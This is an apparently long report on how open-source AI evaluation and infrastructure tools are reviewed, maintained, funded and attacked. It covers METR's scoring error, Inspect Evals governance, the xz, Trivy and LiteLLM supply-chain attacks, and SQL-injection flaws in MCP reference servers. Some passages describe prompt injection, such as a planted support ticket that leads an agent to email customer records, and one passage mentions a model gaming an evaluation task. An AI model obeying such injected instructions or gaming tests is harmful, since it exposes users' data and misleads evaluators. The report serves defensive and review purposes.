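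Outsiders could have looked for the error. The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), linked to a public repository with the code for its figures, and METR also publishes its raw data. But there is no evidence that public code led to the discovery, so the case should not be counted as a success for outside review. METR does not say when the penalty entered the code, so readers cannot tell from its account how long the error went unnoticed in public.

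Barnes's explanation also suggests why checking could have missed the fault. A reviewer who refitted older models with and without the penalty would have seen little change in their 50% horizons and might have concluded that the penalty was harmless. The same line of code became a serious fault because the models improved. Reading transcripts would not have helped, since every success and failure could be scored correctly and the final number could still be wrong.

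### What outsiders did with METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* provides better evidence of outside scrutiny. It uses a method from educational testing to analyse METR's public data. METR's own curve uses only the length of a task, whereas this method also gives each task its own difficulty. Several patterns of growth fitted the past equally well but led to very different forecasts. Models would reach a time horizon of 125 years in about mid-2032 if the logarithm of the horizon grows in a straight line, or around the end of 2029 if it follows an accelerating quadratic curve.

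The author also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. According to the author, METR calculated success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but users care about success on a task picked at random. Hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the author's figure for a randomly chosen task was about 5 minutes.

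People who work with METR replied in the comments that its method does not calculate typical difficulty, since it fits one curve to all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard together. The author accepted that the description had been wrong. One of these commenters also pointed out that METR had older data going back to 2019, and the author reran the analysis with the additional models.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and reached nearly the opposite result, with 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from how the two models handled human completion times. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the times for others, and a field in the public data called "human_source" records which method was used. The outside author had treated both kinds of time alike, so errors in the estimates made the tasks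 look more varied in difficulty than they were. The statistician admitted that the field's name was not especially clear. The statistician's reply also had an error, which was corrected after a reader asked about it: it originally gave the difference from METR's results the wrong way round.

The exchange corrected several mistakes, including at least two made by the reviewers. It worked because the data were public and people who understood the measurements replied. Without those replies, readers would have had a careful analysis claiming a tenfold error and no easy way to know about the estimated task times. The discussion of the 80% horizons does not mention the penalty term, which affected those horizons too.

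After correcting the penalty, METR looked for other weaknesses and found that many were disputable choices rather than mistakes. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The choice of tasks mattered most, with confidence intervals that often ranged from half the reported value to double it. An error of 20% is small compared with these, but it still matters because the penalty pushed recent models' results in the same direction every time, and more data from equally capable models would not have averaged it away.

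A code reviewer can establish that a penalty has no justification, but deciding whether 230 tasks represent the work people care about requires knowledge of that work, which can't be learned from the code alone.

### Reviewing with AI

AI systems can now read far more code than volunteers have time for. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has described both the benefits and the drawbacks. His *A new breed of analyzers* (October 2025) discusses a long list of possible faults that the security researcher Joshua Rogers found with AI-assisted tools. Most were small, but many were real, and the project made about fifty fixes in response. The tools could detect, for instance, when a comment described one behaviour but the code beneath it did something else. This would be useful for reference implementations, where the most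 important faults are often differences between the code and a written description.

The security company AISLE reported in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) that its AI system had discovered all twelve of the vulnerabilities announced on 27 January 2026 in OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed. Some had been in the code since around 2000, despite the extra attention that OpenSSL received after Heartbleed. AISLE sells this kind of analysis and has an interest in publicising its successes, but OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed and repaired the faults. In terms of the formula, the AI system was a reviewer with a much higher p for certain faults.

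Stenberg's earlier post, *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), describes what happens when people send in AI output without checking it. About 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. The false ones could look convincing. Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team typically examined each report, for half an hour to three hours per person.

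If one report in twenty is genuine, the team has to reject nineteen others for each real vulnerability. At the low end of Stenberg's range, with three people spending half an hour on each report, that takes more than 28 hours. An AI tool can produce another false report in minutes. Almost all the work is in confirming reports, the step where experienced people are scarcest.

The curl project had been paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit doubtful reports in bulk. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop at the end of January. This removed an incentive to submit good reports as well as bad ones.

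The accounts from curl are consistent, because the reports differ mainly in what the sender did before submitting them. A useful report includes an input that triggers the fault, the result the reporter expected and the result the program gave. For a safety evaluation, that could be one model reply, the faulty score and a short explanation of why the score is wrong. A maintainer can check such a report in minutes, whether a person or a machine noticed the problem.

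Reanalysis has also become easier, with similar risks. In a discussion of METR's results titled *how to game the metr plot*, one participant used language models to draw new graphs from METR's repository, and warned that the only check had been whether the output looked consistent and reasonable. Anyone who shared the graphs without that warning would make an unreviewed analysis look like an independent check.

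AI systems also write much of the code that needs review. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had adopted coding agents to some extent. These agents can carry out a whole programming task and submit the result as a pull request.

The evidence on how carefully people review AI agents' pull requests is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined the history of public GitHub projects and found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than those written by people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human work, about 14%. However, another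 study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work receives more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a separate reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author fits the formula for Linus's law better, because a developer who misunderstood the task when giving the instructions is likely to miss the same misunderstanding in the code. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent could have the same weakness.

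## Who maintains an open safety tool and who may change it

Reviewers can find a fault and propose a correction, but only a maintainer can add it to the copy that everyone else installs. Anyone who relies on a safety tool therefore has reason to ask who its maintainers are, who pays them and whose changes they accept. The answers differ even between closely related projects such as Inspect and Inspect Evals. A few professional developers have done most of the work on Inspect, the framework. Inspect Evals, the collection of evaluations, grew with the help of volunteers until its maintainers stopped accepting new evaluations.

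### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence whose main condition is that people keep its copyright notice. Inspect's lead developer, JJ Allaire, had earlier worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source tools for data analysis. *Case study* (Allaire, 2024) gave trust as a main reason for openness.

More than 50 people had contributed to the framework by the time Allaire announced Inspect Evals later that year, including some at other governments' safety institutes and leading AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* gives a figure of more than 240 contributors. METR runs its evaluations on a cloud platform it built on top of Inspect, and contributes code back to the framework. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, claims that Anthropic,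 Google DeepMind and the makers of Grok have also adopted it.

Most of those contributors did very little of the work. By August 2025, the fifteen accounts that had opened the most pull requests for Inspect had opened 1,316 in total, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on open-source packages. Two accounts in Allaire's name opened 655 of these and one other account opened 345, so two people probably wrote about three-quarters of them. The package had about 1.9 million downloads in a month and two listed maintainers.

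Having only two main developers may explain the quick answers that won over Apollo Research, but it also meant that the project would suffer if either left. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri from Anthropic. He could keep working on Inspect from outside government because its code is open. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, name the institute and Meridian Labs as Inspect's joint developers.

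### Inspect Evals and its volunteers

Inspect Evals started in May 2024 as a handful of examples for people learning the framework. It became a separate project in November 2024, run jointly by the institute, Arcadia Impact (a London organisation) and the Vector Institute (a Canadian research centre). Arcadia Impact says the institute has paid it to manage the collection since January 2025.

Volunteers did much of the work of adding evaluations. Abbas and colleagues organised them into five-week groups. Before writing any code, each volunteer wrote a plan covering what the evaluation would measure, how it would score answers and how to verify the finished version. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later a draft of the code. The final pull request had to include a report of results. People outside these groups could choose an evaluation from a public list of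 requests and follow a written guide.

Reviewing the plan before any code is written saves work. If a volunteer has misunderstood the scoring rule, a reviewer can correct the plan in one sentence. If the mistake is found after the code is written, the volunteer has to rewrite the code and pay to run the models again.

The project also required unit tests for every custom tool and scorer. A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct result the programmer already knows. For the scorer in the shop-assistant example, a volunteer could have written a test with the reply "I can't share that, but she lives at 12 Mill Lane" and required the scorer to fail it. The student's scorer would have passed it, so the test would have exposed the mistake. But somebody has to think of that reply, and a volunteer who assumes the rule is right will probably test one plain refusal and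 one plain leak, both of which the faulty scorer handles correctly.

Other tests checked that the program could still reach outside resources, such as datasets on Hugging Face. Volunteers also ran each evaluation by hand from beginning to end, and had to do so again whenever someone updated the code. Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate these manual tests because they took so much time.

Reading logs was most important for agent evaluations, which often contain few tasks. If a model failed every task, contributors had to rule out broken tools and other obvious, fixable causes before accepting a score of zero.

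The volunteers usually started from researchers' own code, which Abbas and colleagues found buggy and poorly documented. When a volunteer's results differed from the published ones, it was often because the researchers had left out a detail such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are.

Arcadia Impact attributes the poor code to incentives. Researchers do not write their evaluations for government tests of unreleased models, and they gain little from checking them thoroughly. Someone else has to do those checks if an evaluation is to support a serious decision.

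### Users who repeat the checks

In September 2025, Arcadia Impact asked users of Inspect Evals for feedback. Six people at the UK AI Security Institute and two at its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sent detailed replies. Arcadia Impact summarised these replies in a request for funding.

The government testers did not trust the evaluations enough to use them unchecked. They ran their own quality checks and so duplicated one another's work, although Allaire had started the collection partly to end such duplication. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or nobody had noticed a model gaming the task. An update to outside code could stop an evaluation from running, as when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, or change its results without anyone noticing. Users who wanted a different scorer often had to edit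 the source code, which could introduce new faults.

These were the opinions of eight people, summarised by Arcadia Impact, which wanted $50,000 to fix the problems they described. But the summary is more credible because Arcadia Impact was admitting that important users distrusted its own work. Testers can depend on a collection without taking its results on trust, and the same request also included praise. One researcher at the UK institute called the collection high-quality and "core to the work I do", and another reported that the US centre had based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on the copy in Inspect Evals.

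Staffing explains part of the problem. Arcadia Impact had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff on the project and asked the institute to pay for 3, but the new contract paid for only 1.2. The maintainers aimed to respond to pull requests and bug reports within three days, but they expected to have only about two-thirds of the engineering time needed to do so 80% of the time. They had no time left to look for unreported faults.

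### The register

By May 2026, Inspect Evals held more than 120 evaluations, and on 8 May its maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Contributors now keep the code for a new evaluation in a separate repository and send Inspect Evals a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals lists the evaluation in a public register, with instructions for installing it from that repository.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. First, evaluations in a single package have to share their dependencies, so the package can't support both an evaluation that needs an old version of a library to give stable results and one that needs the latest version. Installing each evaluation separately avoids the conflict. Second, users want reliable evaluations, but thoroughly checking every submission discouraged contributors and became unmanageable as the collection grew. The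 maintainers followed the example of Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, whose shared collection had also become too large to maintain in one place.

To enter the register, a repository must use Inspect, mark its tests in the standard way, include a standard packaging file and fix the versions of outside assets such as datasets. The maintainers also run some quality checks, but most of the results inform users rather than block a listing. They call the present checks "fairly minimal" and are considering minimum standards. Before the change, according to Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* for contributors, a human maintainer read the code of each new evaluation and accepted it only once satisfied that it was correct.

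The maintainers also changed the rules for changing the evaluations they already held. In May 2026, they still welcomed corrections from anyone, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. Contributors could use AI coding agents, but a human had to review and test the code before submitting it and reply to human reviewers themselves. According to the package page for a later version, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance. The project asks anyone else who finds a fault to open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it.

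That page gives no reason for the restriction. The restriction may be meant to save reviewers' time, which AI-written submissions can quickly use up, as they did at curl. But an outsider who has already written a correct fix must wait for someone else to make it.

The same page lists Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer of Inspect Evals. The package's details still list the UK AI Security Institute as the author, so a user could easily assume that the institute continues to check the contents.

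### Who answers for a wrong score

If the doctoral student in the shop-assistant example finished her evaluation after 8 May 2026, she would keep the code in her own repository and ask for a listing. No volunteer would rewrite her scorer line by line, and no maintainer would have to approve it. The evaluation could meet all four requirements even if its scorer counted replies as refusals when they gave the address away.

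A stranger who later found the fault would have to report it to her, and she might have finished her doctorate and moved on. But under the new arrangement, users run her original code, so nobody can add mistakes while copying it into a shared collection. She can also publish a correction without waiting for another project's maintainers.

The people who can correct a fault now depend on where the code is kept.

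| Code | Who can correct it for other users | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Report the fault or propose a change |
| Evaluations stored in Inspect Evals | Generality Labs and the contributors it has approved | Open an issue and upload logs |
| Evaluations listed in the register | The owner of each repository | Whatever the owner allows |

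Nobody in the table guarantees that a score is right. For a listed evaluation, its author is responsible for the scorer, and Inspect Evals is responsible for little more than the accuracy of the listing. An organisation that bases a release decision on the score has to do its own check of the evaluation, as the government testers were already doing in 2025.

Users may also need the records behind an old score, which maintaining the code does not preserve. Qin and Tong, researchers at Wuhan University, examined the 124 eligible evaluations in one fixed version of Inspect Evals. For each, they looked for enough evidence to reconstruct a past claim about models' results, and they found it for only 14. In most of the other 110, either nothing linked the necessary evidence to the claim or the results for the models being compared were missing. Nine of the 110 had no record of the judge's grading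 decisions.

These 110 evaluations may work well. Qin and Tong set a demanding standard, and anyone can still run the code on a current model. But a new run produces new replies, so it can't show how someone arrived at an old figure. To show that, somebody has to keep the original logs and publish them with the claim.

AgentDojo, one of the 14, shows why this matters. It tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection. Under the published counting method, 20.8% of attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Another documented method, which takes account of whether the agent completed the user's task, gives 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did best under both methods. The recorded attacks were the same, so a reader who has the records can discover that the order of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini depends on the counting method.

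### The right to publish a release

Restricting who may submit code also makes it harder for a stranger to slip in something malicious. But most users install a release from a package registry such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) rather than code straight from the repository, and whoever holds the publishing rights can put anything into a release. An attacker can gain those rights by earning the maintainers' trust or by stealing their credentials.

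In the xz case of 2024, the attacker earned permission to change the code. Most Linux systems include xz, a compression program that a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful changes in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February and March 2024, published two releases with a hidden backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on some Linux machines through their remote-login service.

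The script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository, so people who read only the repository could not have seen how it worked. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before the releases had reached most stable versions of Linux. A rule that admits only approved contributors would not have stopped Jia Tan, who would have qualified for approval. Having too few maintainers is a security risk, because an overworked maintainer has good reason to accept help from someone who seems competent.

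Thieves carried out two linked attacks in March 2026. The first was on Trivy, an open-source scanner that many software projects run automatically to look for known security flaws. Its owner, Aqua Security, published a timeline in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal an access token, a kind of password for programs. Trivy's team found out and replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used those to publish a malicious release. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so projects that requested an old, trusted version received the attackers' code. It stole passwords and keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

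One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Dholakia and Jaff run the company behind LiteLLM, and their *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) explains that the project had not pinned Trivy to a specific version and kept long-lived publishing credentials where the scan could read them. On 24 March, attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM. They had not changed the main branch of its public repository, so even a perfect review of that code would have missed the attack.

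According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer estimate fits the number of downloads better. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so even if every installation had been of a malicious release, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000.

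Safety testers can be exposed to such an attack without choosing to use LiteLLM themselves. Promptfoo, a widely used program for testing AI applications, can connect to models through the library, according to Sacra. A tester's machine is also an attractive target because it often holds keys to several companies' models.

PyPI recommends two defences for users. The first is a lock file that records each dependency's version number and digital fingerprint, so that the installer rejects altered code. For add-ons such as Trivy's, Aqua Security advises users to specify the exact commit, which identifies one state of the code, rather than a version label, because anyone with sufficient rights can move the label. PyPI's second defence is to set the installer to ignore any release less than three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but not the xz backdoor, which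 went undetected for about five weeks. PyPI also warns users to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

Aqua Security says a similar delay protected its paid product, which it builds from a separate copy of Trivy. That copy lags behind the open version and takes in changes only after a security review, so it missed an attack. The private fork in the shop-assistant example did harm because it missed a correction. A fork's owner can receive corrections and keep out attacks only by reviewing new releases regularly, which takes staff.

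Maintainers can make stolen credentials less useful. PyPI lets them publish with tokens that expire quickly, and LiteLLM has adopted this method. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

### Who pays the maintainers

Somebody has to pay for the time a maintainer spends on all of this. Arcadia Impact's contract with the UK AI Security Institute was worth £53,000 for September to November 2025. Arcadia sought another $50,000 through Manifund, a website where individuals distribute donors' money. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his allocation. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, supplied the last $20,000, although he wrote that evaluations were not his field. Both thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn estimated the work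 deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Government testers in two countries were therefore using a collection whose staffing for the next three months depended partly on whether two or three people agreed to make small grants. Without the money, Arcadia Impact expected that most reviews and repairs would nearly stop, or that its managers would have much less time for the project.

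A commercial company can pay its maintainers more reliably, but its owners can also sell it. Promptfoo's founders started the company in 2024, and by March 2026 more than 350,000 developers had used its software. On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would continue to support models from a range of companies.

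Developers can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'. OpenAI could favour its own models without falsifying any result, for instance by giving engineers less time to write attacks that work on them. Outsiders could look for signs of this in the public code, but they would struggle to prove why a test was missing. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* called OpenAI's public commitments limited but still important for current users. Neither company's announcement promised a minimum number of engineers, a period of support or an independent body to oversee the tests.

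Ten days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would also buy Astral, which makes the installer that Inspect Evals recommends in its instructions. OpenAI said it planned to support Astral's open-source products.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would affect many more safety tools, because their evaluations often download data from its site. The companies signed an agreement on 3 September 2026 for about $12.9 billion (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

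Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice is examining whether the deal would harm competition, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which relays a Reuters report. Officials are also asking about Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about their access to that software, and Nvidia pledged to keep it open.

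### What a licence protects after a sale

The MIT licence on Promptfoo's command-line tool has no expiry date and no clause that lets a new owner withdraw it. If OpenAI dropped support for a competitor's models, users could fork the last version that supported them. The same licence covers Inspect, so other organisations could continue developing it if the UK government stopped.

The licence does not oblige the owner to publish future versions on the same terms. It also does not give anyone else the right to use the project's publishing account, so users who type the usual installation command will receive whatever the new owner releases. People who fork the project have to publish from a different account, normally under a different name, and persuade users to switch. A lock file gives users time to decide by keeping them on the version it records until they change it.

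An open-source licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep maintaining a tool. Promptfoo had 23 employees when it agreed to the sale, and a fork would need people who understood the code as well as they did. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reported that about $1 billion of the price Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face is for keeping its staff.

A dataset's licence may allow users to keep copies, but it does not require Hugging Face to continue distributing the dataset or to keep its prices and conditions the same. Evaluators who want to be sure of having the data next year should store a copy now, if the licence permits it.

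### Who benefits from community work

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that much of the benefit of volunteer-built evaluations and tools goes, without any sale, to large companies that train closed models and have little commitment to open source. This transfer of value is less visible than a sale, and volunteers who believe they are creating a shared resource may be helping a few companies become more powerful.

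The funding of Inspect Evals gives this argument some support. If Husain is right, several of the richest AI companies use Inspect, and Inspect Evals provides ready-made tests to any Inspect user. But Abbas and colleagues and Arcadia Impact name a government institute, a philanthropic foundation and individual grant-makers as the project's funders. Arcadia Impact also paid some contractors from its own budget. A company that used the tests without contributing would save the cost of writing them, while others paid to maintain them.

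However, the volunteers lose nothing when a company runs their evaluation, and people who write safety tests generally want AI companies to use them. Some companies also contribute to the tools. Allaire counted leading AI developers among Inspect's contributors in 2024, and bug reports from users have helped its maintainers decide what to improve. Tan and colleagues argue their case without measuring how much value companies take from any safety tool. Their complaint is strongest where a company relies on a tool and leaves others to maintain it.

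They want public institutions to fund and maintain open AI systems. Inspect Evals had such a funder, the UK institute, from the beginning. But the institute also has a limited budget, and in late 2025 it paid for fewer maintainers than before, even though it used the collection in its own research and the number of users was growing.

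## How example code ends up in production

Inspect Evals has too few maintainers, but a lot of example code has none, because its authors wrote it to explain something and expected readers to write their own version. Developers put it into real services anyway. Some of the best-documented cases come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

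An MCP server is a small program that offers a model a set of tools, such as searching a database or reading a file. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model reads these to decide when to call the tool. Anthropic published reference servers for popular services, including GitHub, Slack and several databases, to show developers how to write their own.

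These servers are AI infrastructure rather than safety tools, but they spread for reasons that apply equally to a published scorer or guardrail. They came from a trusted organisation and ran straight away, and people who copied the code did not automatically receive later repairs. The damage differs, because a copied server may let an attacker into a database, while a copied scorer may give the wrong leak rate for years.

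### From official example to forgotten copy

Developers usually start copying example code because of who published it. A developer who wants an AI assistant to answer questions about a company's database could write a server from scratch, or use one from the organisation that designed the protocol. One guide for developers, *modelcontextprotocol/servers*, recommends the official collection because every server runs with a single command and because Anthropic maintains it, which the guide presents as a reason to trust it.

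Once the command works, the developer has little reason to look further. She tries the server on a test database, gets a sensible answer and shows her colleagues. Later, somebody replaces the test database's address with that of the real one. The change takes one line in a configuration file, and nobody has to read the server's code or the page that describes its limits.

In the README, the introductory page of its public repository, the Model Context Protocol project describes its servers as "educational examples" and says they are not ready for production. It asks developers to work out their own security requirements and add suitable safeguards. But most developers install the servers from a package registry, so they can use one for months without opening the repository.

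Eventually the publisher retires the example. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic moved the PostgreSQL server and others that it considered not ready for production into an archive, which now holds thirteen servers. Archiving a server ends repairs to it but doesn't remove it from the registry or notify its users, whose copies keep running with whatever faults they had when they were copied.

### The PostgreSQL server

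Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, let a model read data and was supposed to prevent it from changing any. It was probably the closest of the reference servers to a safety tool, since a company might let a model search its customer records only on the understanding that the model could not delete them.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that the protection failed. The server had a form of SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-known flaws in web software. It lets an attacker make a database run commands that the program should have refused. Someone who could influence the model's requests, perhaps just by typing into a customer chatbot, could alter the data or delete all of it.

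Anthropic released the first version of the server on 19 November 2024, and a security researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent its own with a fix on 1 April 2025. On 9 April it offered the same fix to Zed Industries, which maintained a fork of the server and published a corrected version that day. Anthropic corrected its repository on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day.

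Anthropic never published the corrected version on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript programs, so anyone who installs the package with the usual command still gets the flaw. In a public message to the project's maintainers, a developer who signs as wei calculated that the last npm release was 541 days old on 30 May 2026. It therefore dates from early December 2024, about a week after the flaw was first reported. Unlike the compromised releases of Trivy and LiteLLM, this package reached users as its publisher intended.

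Datadog recommends connecting the server through a database account without write permission, so that the database refuses any change even if the server lets the command through. This only partly solves the problem, because the server reused its connections and one user could alter a setting that made other users' queries fail.

Downloads of the server rose after Anthropic retired it. Datadog counted about 21,000 a week from npm in August 2025, a month after Anthropic deprecated the package. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, gives monthly figures of 100,059 for November 2025 and 312,391 for a month in spring 2026. The latest weekly figure, in Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, was 61,057 in April 2026, nearly three times Datadog's. In August 2026, Yaw Labs, which makes a rival server, still described the npm version as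 unpatched and said Anthropic had not released a replacement, according to the product description in Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*.

Download counts are a poor measure of risk because an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day. Pauly, who sells a competing product, accepts that the total includes demonstrations and experiments on small test databases, and he thinks the server is good enough for those. He believes a growing number of teams also use it on real data, but the download figures cannot show how many.

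### Where the warning goes missing

A warning works only if people see it before they rely on the program. Pauly complains that the npm page for the PostgreSQL server does not mention that the server is archived. Wei found that the package had no link to a repository, so a user who wanted to read the warning would have had to search for it. Wei also asked the maintainers to mark the package as deprecated if they had retired it.

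The package was apparently already deprecated. Registry data in ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* label it as such, and Datadog dates the change to July 2025. If two people investigating the package overlooked the label, a developer in a hurry may well do the same. An AI application also typically starts its servers in the background, so any message from the installer may end up in a log that nobody reads.

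In April 2026, the official README listed the PostgreSQL server as archived, but the sample configuration further down still started that server. A reader who copied the sample would have installed the server despite the warning at the top of the page not to use it in production.

Forks preserve old documents along with old code. One fork of the Model Context Protocol repository, still online in August 2026, has an earlier README that lists since-archived servers as current examples and lacks the warning. The README in another Model Context Protocol fork also lacks it. The owners may have copied the repository before Anthropic added the warning, rather than deleting it themselves.

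Other websites describe the servers in their own words, and some contradict the warning. AgentWiki's *MCP Servers* and a catalogue page of the same name both say that the collection provides "production-ready integrations" for databases and other services. According to Pauly, ChatGPT also suggests the PostgreSQL server first. A developer who follows such a suggestion gets a command to run and may never learn of the warning.

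Publishers have better options than a longer warning. The sample configuration installs the PostgreSQL server from npm without specifying a version, so a final corrected release would have reached many users without any action from them. A demonstration can also enforce its own limits, for example by blocking connections to any database outside the developer's computer until someone changes a setting named "I understand that this is a demonstration". Some people would change the setting without thinking, but they would at least have seen the warning.

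### Copies that nobody updates

A final release would not have helped people who had copied the source code. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, another database program. The article reports that people had forked or copied the server's code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it.

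Trend Micro, which sells security products, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical customer-support system. An attacker uses the database flaw to store a false support ticket containing instructions for an AI model. Later, an AI agent reads the ticket during routine work, follows the instructions and emails customer records to the attacker. The flaw alone would have exposed one database, but because the agent treats the database's contents as trusted and has access to email, the attacker can reach far beyond it.

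Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025, two weeks after the server was archived. Anthropic replied that the report was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration. It planned no patch, so Trend Micro published instructions for owners to fix their own copies.

The figure of 5,000 counts forks of the entire collection, not the SQLite server in particular, because people on GitHub fork a whole repository. Many people also fork a repository to propose a change or save it for later, and never run the code. legost.in's *MCP Servers* counted 10,968 forks of the reference collection on 10 June 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use any one server either. Trend Micro says that thousands of agents now contain the vulnerable code, many of them probably in production, but it gives no count of working systems.

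Anyone who runs a copy has to repair it without Anthropic's help. Forks on GitHub are public, so a researcher could search them for the faulty lines and contact the owners. Outsiders can't do that for code that a company's engineers pasted into a private product.

A broader study supports the idea that copies inherit faults. For *Stars Don't Save You*, TrendAI used AI to examine 9,695 publicly available MCP servers and checked a random sample of the findings by hand. It found security problems in 2,259 servers (23%), not counting those whose only problem was a missing login. Repositories with no changes of their own had the most problems on average. TrendAI says these are probably mirrors and untouched forks that inherited their faults from the original.

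The same study found that servers with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", had about as many problems on average as servers with few. Verification badges from MCP directories made no significant difference either. There is reason for some caution about these results, because TrendAI sells products that protect such servers and automated analysis can report faults that are not real. The study is evidence that faults survive copying, but it did not trace how many of the servers began as copies of Anthropic's, so it doesn't show how many faults came from the reference collection.

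### Educational examples or official code

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. An example has to be short enough to understand, and the PostgreSQL server was about 130 lines long. It had no time limit on queries, no limit on the number of rows it returned and no way to hide a column of passwords from the model. Adding these controls would have made the server safer but harder to learn from. Anthropic also gave the code away, warned people about its limits and archived the servers it did not want to maintain. Even Pauly, whose business depends on people wanting something better, thinks it was right to treat the PostgreSQL server as a demonstration.

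Critics reply that people deploy official code whatever its authors intended. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) makes this argument about three flaws in Anthropic's reference server for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. The flaws became public on 20 January 2026. Two let the server work outside the folder its owner had chosen, because the code did not check the location. The third let unchecked text reach Git, which could then do things the user had not intended. An attacker might exploit the flaws through prompt injection, without direct access to the victim's computer.

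Kennedy, who works for a security company, says developers are meant to replicate the reference servers in their own products. If she is right, developers who follow the example may reproduce its flaws. Her company's study of 2,614 MCP servers found that 82% used file operations that can allow access outside the permitted folder. Those servers weren't necessarily vulnerable, because developers can use these operations safely by adding the right checks. But most of the servers studied needed such checks, and the official example lacked them.

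The Git server is one of the seven examples that the project still maintains, so its users can get repairs by updating. Users of the retired PostgreSQL server have no corrected official release to install. Developers who modeled their own servers on the Git server still have to make the repairs themselves.

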